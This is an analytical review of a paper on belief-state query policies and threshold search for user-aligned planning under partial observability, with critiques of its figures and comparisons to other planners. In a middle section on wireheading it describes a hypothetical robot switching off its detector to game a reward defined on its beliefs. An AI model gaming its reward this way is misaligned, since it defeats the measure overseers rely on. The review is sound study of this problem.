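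These figures also reflect speed, because the table uses the solutions Nelder-Mead and Particle Swarm had found by PRS's time limit, although both had up to an hour. Nelder-Mead needs 100,000 runs to evaluate its 100 starting settings, compared with 800 runs for PRS's 20 settings. Poor settings are also slow to test, because the agent takes longer to reach the goal and must update its belief state at every step. PRS can abandon such a setting after a few runs.

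The percentages that Bramblett and Srivastava give for Spaceship Repair don't match their table when calculated in the usual way. They put PRS-Bolt's cost 15.68% below that of random thresholds, but the table's costs are 8.52 and 9.97, which is a 14.5% reduction. Dividing the difference by the average of the two costs gives their figure. They also write that Nelder-Mead and Particle Swarm had costs 7.73% higher than PRS-Epsilon's and goal rates 18.31% higher. PRS-Epsilon's results were the same as PRS-Bolt's on this problem, so in the table Nelder-Mead's cost is only 3.5% higher and its goal rate 5.8% higher, while Particle Swarm's are 2.0% and 4.4% higher. Results from the full hour probably don't explain the mismatch, since the two optimisers would have had to get worse with more time. The percentages may be left over from an earlier round of experiments.

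Even so, both optimisers reached the goal slightly more often than PRS, at a slightly higher cost. PRS-Bolt's figures fit a robot that walks straight to the ship's station, arriving at step 5 and succeeding half the time. A robot that first waits for more readings can choose its station better but arrives later. Arriving at step 12 raises the goal rate without lowering the cost, so minimising expected cost is not the same as maximising the chance of success.

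The three main selection rules performed similarly, though PRS-Local was slower. It uses the standard deviation of costs, and because the best policies here had unusually consistent costs, it spent time on worse but more variable pieces. Two other rules did badly on Store Visit. PRS-Global tries every piece that might beat the current best, and its average cost was 38.07 when time ran out. PRS-Max mostly selects the piece with the most variable costs, and it averaged 58.16, no better than random thresholds. Theorem 4 also applies to PRS-Max if its exploration rate falls slowly enough, but convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee a useful answer after five minutes.

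### Planners that never saw the rules

Bramblett and Srivastava also ran two well-known POMDP solvers that choose actions without a rule list. SARSOP (2009) computes a policy in advance, concentrating on belief states that good behaviour is likely to reach. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) says it is usually considered the best solver of this kind for small and moderate problems. DESPOT (2013) plans again at each step, using a sample of possible futures. A longer paper on the method, *DESPOT* (2016), reports that it is competitive with SARSOP on moderate problems and scales much better, to problems with up to 10⁵⁶ states.

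SARSOP did not converge on a policy, which Bramblett and Srivastava attribute to the long horizon. DESPOT could not run on Lane Merger, the problem with the most states and the most branching, and it reached the goal in only 0.5% of runs on Graph Rock Sample. On the remaining two problems, it beat PRS on expected cost, by 20.0% on Spaceship Repair and 13.3% on Store Visit, but it complied with the user's rules in 7.3% of the Spaceship Repair runs and none of the Store Visit runs.

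Bramblett and Srivastava counted a DESPOT run as compliant if any threshold setting could have produced its sequence of actions, given the observations. They tested this with the same inequalities that the search uses.

This test is lenient because each run can comply under a different setting, so a solver could pass every run even if no single setting accounted for all its behaviour. It is also strict, because one wrong action makes the whole run fail. Suppose the robot waits, gets an error reading for the ship and sets off for the ship's station. The next reading is an all-clear, which returns the ship's probability to 0.50, but the robot keeps walking. The initial wait required Θ₂ to be at least 0.5, and walking on requires it to be lower. The run fails, even though many users would find the robot's behaviour sensible. We therefore can't tell from a 0% compliance rate on Store Visit whether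 DESPOT went against the user's wishes throughout or broke one rule per run.

The 20.0% cost reduction on Spaceship Repair also needs care, because it doesn't reliably measure how much following the user's preferences raises the expected cost. DESPOT ran on "variations" of the test problems, written in a different format. In the original problem, even a robot that knew exactly what was broken would need five steps when the ship is broken (half of cases) and seven when only the robot is (a quarter), and it would fail at a cost of 12 in the remaining quarter. Its expected cost would be 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 12 = 7.25, which is only 15% below PRS-Bolt's 8.52. Either the variation was easier than the original, or the 20.0% was calculated from some other baseline.

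DESPOT and SARSOP did not have those preferences as input, so their low compliance is unsurprising. It confirms that a planner designed only to reach the goal won't satisfy the rules by chance. The rule lists also contain a good deal of strategy. In Graph Rock Sample, the rover's rules are to scan doubtful rocks, sample the promising ones and then leave, so PRS has to find only three numbers. DESPOT had to work out the whole plan, so its 0.5% success rate is evidence for the value of that human advice as much as for PRS.

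A newer solver might also have done better without advice. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) introduces one that clearly outperformed a parallel version of DESPOT on a rock-sampling problem with two agents, 20 rocks and 625 possible actions, at every planning time tested.

The experiments don't compare against any other method that takes a user's requirements into account. Bramblett and Srivastava discuss several, including some that express requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "visit the bank before the store". These methods either reward compliance or require a minimum probability of it. Bramblett and Srivastava object that the user has to balance compliance against the goal by hand and gets no guarantee, but they didn't measure how well these methods perform.

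Other planners put a limit on risk. In *ConstrainedZero* (2024), Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the probability of failure from the belief state and used that estimate to keep a planner's actions within a safety limit. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024), which appeared only a month before the NeurIPS conference, also enforces probabilistic constraints while planning. A limit on the chance of an accident could express part of what the Lane Merger user wants, but not an order of preference such as "repair the robot before the ship".

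A more direct comparison would restrict DESPOT at each step to actions allowed by at least one threshold setting that is consistent with the run so far. Every run would then pass the compliance test, and any remaining difference in cost would come from the planning method rather than the user's rules.

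## What "user-aligned" means here and what it leaves out

Bramblett and Srivastava call a policy user-aligned if it follows the user's rule list under some setting of the thresholds. A policy with random thresholds is as user-aligned as the one PRS finds, so the term describes how the agent acts and doesn't imply that the user would like the result. Their reasoning for this definition starts with the trouble people have writing reward functions.

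### Rewards, beliefs and wireheading

The argument runs as follows:

1. Users can't reliably write reward functions. Even experts working on simple problems need a lot of trial and error, and may still get behaviour they didn't intend.
2. Partial observability makes this harder. Users' requirements are usually about the full state, which the agent can't see, and a reward defined on the agent's beliefs can lead to wireheading.
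3. Rules that test beliefs, combined with a goal defined on the true state, avoid wireheading.
4. A planner can therefore guarantee alignment without anyone designing a reward.

Wireheading means that an agent earns reward by tampering with the measure of success. If the reward depends on beliefs, the agent can do this by controlling what it learns. Suppose the robot in Spaceship Repair earned a point for every step at which Pr[ship broken] was below 0.6, and could switch off the ship's detector. With a 75% detector running, the first reading moves the probability from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25, with equal chances, so the robot earns a point for that step only half the time. With the detector off, the probability stays at 0.5 and the robot earns a point at every step. The robot therefore does best by switching the detector off, even though this doesn't make the ship any less likely to be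 broken.

The example depends on the cut-off at 0.6. An agent with correct beliefs can't expect an observation to change a probability on average, since half of 0.75 plus half of 0.25 is 0.5. If the reward were 1 − Pr[ship broken], it would average 0.5 with the detector on or off, so the robot would gain nothing by choosing one over the other. But a requirement with a phrase like "fairly sure" does have a cut-off, so the danger applies to the kind of requirement the paper is about.

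A BSQ policy removes the agent's incentive to steer its beliefs toward comforting ones. The cost depends on the true state, so a comforting belief doesn't lower it. The rule list also prescribes an action for every belief state, so the agent has no free choices to use for steering its beliefs. Ordinary POMDP planners such as DESPOT avoid this kind of wireheading too, because they also use rewards on the true state. But such rewards can't express requirements about acting under uncertainty, such as "scan if you don't know where you are", because those depend on what the agent knows.

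The conclusion in step 4 is still too strong. The goal and the penalty of 1 per step form a simple reward function, and somebody has to specify the goal correctly. The search can also adjust the thresholds that give the user's words their meaning, and an ordinary planner has no such thresholds.

### What the guarantee covers

In every run, the agent takes the action that the user's rules prescribe for its current belief state, with the same thresholds throughout. This is guaranteed regardless of how well the search went, because the agent executes those rules directly.

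The guarantee is about beliefs, so in Lane Merger the car can follow its rules and still merge into another vehicle that its sensor missed. The policies PRS-Bolt found there fail in about one run in 250, even though the car follows the rules in all of those runs.

If the model is correct, a rule on beliefs limits risk. If the car merges only when the probability of a safe gap is above 0.95, fewer than 5% of its merges will be unsafe in the long run. But if the user leaves the threshold for PRS to choose and PRS sets it to 0.6, the guarantee is only that fewer than 40% will be unsafe.

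The model also has to be accurate. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) lists dependence on the model as one of two main limitations of belief states, along with the computation needed to update them. Suppose the ship's detector is right 60% of the time but the model uses 75%. When error readings outnumber the others by two, the robot calculates a 0.90 probability that the ship is broken, but the correct figure is 0.69. If the threshold is 0.85, the robot follows the rule and sets off for the ship even though the correct probability is below the threshold.

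One way to deal with this is to track a set of beliefs instead of a single one. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, consider systems such as an aircraft that taxis by camera, where engineers know how the system moves but must estimate the camera's error rates from limited data. They put a confidence interval around each error rate and track a set that includes every belief consistent with those intervals and the observations so far. A shield, which filters the agent's actions, then allows an action only if its probability of being safe is high enough under every belief in the set. The calculation is manageable only for their smaller models, and the method still assumes that engineers know exactly how the system moves.

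A BSQ policy could use such a set too, but the rule list might then fail to pick an action. For example, if the set contains both 0.6 and 0.8 as probabilities that the robot is broken, and the threshold is 0.7, neither the rule nor its negation holds for the whole set. The user would have to specify what to do in such cases.

Bramblett and Srivastava also assume that belief updates are exact. They say that more complex problems would require approximate belief states. The agent would then apply the rules to its approximation, and a small error near a threshold could trigger the wrong rule.

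### How the search sets the meaning of "high likelihood"

PRS looks for the thresholds that lead to the goal soonest, and these may switch a rule off. An appendix on limitations gives an example that uses the Graph Rock Sample rules, but with a formal goal of just reaching the exit. The user still wants a sample of each rock type and relies on the rules to get them. Since stopping for rocks takes time, PRS would set the thresholds so that no rock was worth scanning or sampling, and the rover would drive straight to the exit. By the paper's definition this behaviour is user-aligned, because under the last rule the rover leaves when no rock qualifies. Bramblett and Srivastava call this an obvious misalignment between the goal and the rules, and warn that other cases can be more subtle.

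Their Spaceship Repair experiment seems to contain one of the subtler cases, in which the best "aligned" policy ignores both the readings and the user's preference for repairing the robot. Bramblett and Srivastava report the cost of the policy PRS found but not its thresholds, so this is an inference from the results. The reported cost of 8.52 and success rate of 49.8% fit a robot that walks straight to the ship's station, which would cost 8.5 on average. Walking straight to the robot's own station, seven steps away, would cost 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 12 = 9.5. A policy that behaved differently in a few runs would give nearly the same numbers, so the match isn't proof.

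The robot gets four readings before its last decision on the way to the ship, and these determine which thresholds would produce this behaviour. With this experiment's detectors, four error readings raise the probability that the robot is broken to 0.988, so if Θ₁ is 0.988 or more, the robot's rule never applies during the walk. Four all-clear readings lower the probability that the ship is broken to 0.309, so if Θ₂ is below that, the robot never stops walking to the ship. A "high" likelihood would then mean at least 98.8% for the robot and less than 31% for the ship.

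In half of all runs, the robot would walk to a working ship's station to attempt the kind of repair the user most wanted to avoid. The gPOMDP leaves out the new faults that repairs can cause, so nothing in the model led PRS to avoid ship repairs.

With both thresholds open, the Spaceship rules permit always going to the ship, always going to the robot's own station, and waiting forever. The requirement that a policy have some chance of success excludes waiting forever. The rules themselves do exclude inconsistency between one decision and another.

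### Restricting the thresholds

The natural remedy is to let the user set a range for each threshold. PRS appears to allow this already, because it builds its starting piece from a separate domain of values for each threshold, and that domain doesn't have to run from 0 to 1. The theorems would still hold, since a smaller domain can't contain more regions than a larger one. Bramblett and Srivastava don't discuss this option.

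A range can make the agent slower. Suppose the Spaceship user requires both thresholds to be at least 0.6. Both probabilities start at 0.5, so the robot has to wait. One error reading about itself is enough to send it to its own station, but the ship's detector is only 55% accurate. A lead of two error readings raises the ship's probability to just 0.599, so the robot needs a lead of three. It therefore waits at least one step before the seven-step walk to its own station, or at least three before the five-step walk to the ship. If the stations lie in opposite directions, it can't reach either one before step 8. At most three quarters of runs can succeed, so the expected cost is at least 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 12 = 9.0, compared with 8.5 for walking straight to the ship.

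The user could also write the same threshold into both rules, as the Store Visit rules do, so that "high" means the same thing for the robot and the ship. Any shared threshold below 0.5 would send the robot towards its own station first, and any higher one would make it wait, so it could never set off for the ship immediately. A shared threshold near 0 would still let the robot ignore its detectors and walk to its own station, so the user would also need to restrict the threshold to a range.

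In the rock example, capping Θ₁ at 0.9 would require the rover to sample any rock of a needed type whose estimated probability of being safe was at least 90%. The user would have to limit Θ₂ as well, because PRS could otherwise set it so high that the rover never scanned a rock and no estimate reached 90%.

The user still has to choose the ranges, and might not know that a 55% detector needs a lead of three readings to support a probability above 0.6. But a range is easier to give than an exact number, and the thresholds PRS returns are easy to read. A user who saw that the robot would repair itself only when more than 98.8% sure could object before anyone switched it on.

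### Other ways to constrain an agent

Mazzi and colleagues also use rules on belief probabilities, but they take the missing details from records of past behaviour. As Bramblett and Srivastava describe it, the Mazzi group's 2021 method combines an expert's rule templates with execution traces to build a shield against irregular actions, and its 2023 method learns from traces when each action is appropriate. "High likelihood" then means roughly what it meant in the recorded runs, so a search can't redefine it for speed. But this approach requires records, and any bad habits they contain may carry over. Bramblett and Srivastava's approach needs no records, and they call the two complementary. The records could also supply the ranges within which PRS searches.

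Temporal logic lets the user make statements about outcomes. Bramblett and Srivastava objected that existing methods require the user to balance such a statement against the goal.

That objection doesn't apply if the goal is part of the statement. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, test a version of the rock problem in which the robot must sample a good rock, then reach the exit, and never enter or sample a bad rock. A user could still forget to include the good rock in the formula, but if it is included, a planner can't satisfy the formula without sampling one.

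Their method also shows that a reward on beliefs doesn't have to be exploitable. It looks for sets of states where a single policy is certain to satisfy the formula from every state in the set. The reward for a belief state is the largest probability it gives to any such set. Suppose the agent has a 0.5 probability of being somewhere that going left always works, and 0.3 of being somewhere that going right always works. The reward is 0.5, not 0.8, because the agent can't do both. A policy that succeeds with at least that probability always exists, so the agent can't earn reward for success it can't achieve. On a small example, an earlier method without this safeguard reported certain success but produced a policy that never satisfied the formula, while the policy from Zhou and colleagues succeeded with a probability of at least 0.8.

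On the rock problem, their planner satisfied the formula with a probability of 0.453 on a 4 × 4 grid and 0.180 on a 7 × 7 grid. It maximises the chance of a good outcome but has no way to include a preference about how the agent acts, such as "don't sample unless you're fairly sure".

*On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal logic without probabilities. The controller must satisfy the formula whatever the values of the variables it can't observe. This is a guarantee about the true state, which BSQ policies don't offer, but many problems have no such controller. One example is Spaceship Repair, where no behaviour reaches the goal if neither component is broken.

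A user might instead restrict the form of the policy. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can search for a policy that fits into a small decision tree and performs well enough in every model in a set. A logic solver fixes some of the policy's choices, and a model checker calculates the best result still possible. If that result is too low, the solver rejects every policy with those choices in one step. The method can find the smallest tree that works, or prove that no tree of a given size does.

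A BSQ rule list is also a small, readable structure, but its user writes the tests and actions and leaves only the numbers to be chosen. Heck and colleagues let the solver choose the actions, within any logical constraints the user adds, such as "move in the same direction on all tiles of the same colour". Their method handles uncertainty about the model, which the BSQ guarantee doesn't cover. However, their policies depend on states or observations, not on how sure the agent is.

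### Preferences, constraints, policies

Bramblett and Srivastava changed their name for the rule lists more than once. They used "BSQ preferences" in May 2024, "BSQ constraints" in the copy on their lab's website, *Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned Planning under Partial Observability*, and "parameterized BSQ policies" in the final paper. The final term is the most accurate, because a rule list with its thresholds set leaves the planner no choice of action. A planner can weigh a preference against other aims, and a constraint usually leaves it some choice.

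Bramblett and Srivastava write in the final paper that the method could benefit non-experts by letting them give their requirements directly to a solver, and that users could encode safety constraints "with enforceable guarantees over the belief state". The second claim is correct as worded, though a reader could easily mistake it for a guarantee about accidents. They didn't test the first claim. The paper includes no study with human participants, and the preferences it attributes to "the user" belong to invented problems. Someone also had to write those preferences in first-order logic, which for Store Visit takes statements about two pairs of coordinates at once. Bramblett and Srivastava list helping users express their requirements as future work.

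They also worry that malicious users could encode harmful preferences. They suggest designing goals so that a harmful outcome makes the goal unreachable, as when the rover in Graph Rock Sample breaks after sampling an unsafe rock. This would also help with honest mistakes. If a needless repair could disable the ship and end the mission, PRS would tend to make the robot check first. But this approach wouldn't protect against someone who controls both the goal and the rules. It also amounts to careful reward design, which the rule lists were supposed to make unnecessary.

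Bramblett and Srivastava call for methods that detect mismatches between the goal and the rules, and that help the user understand and fix them. They do not appear to have published a follow-up by December 2026.
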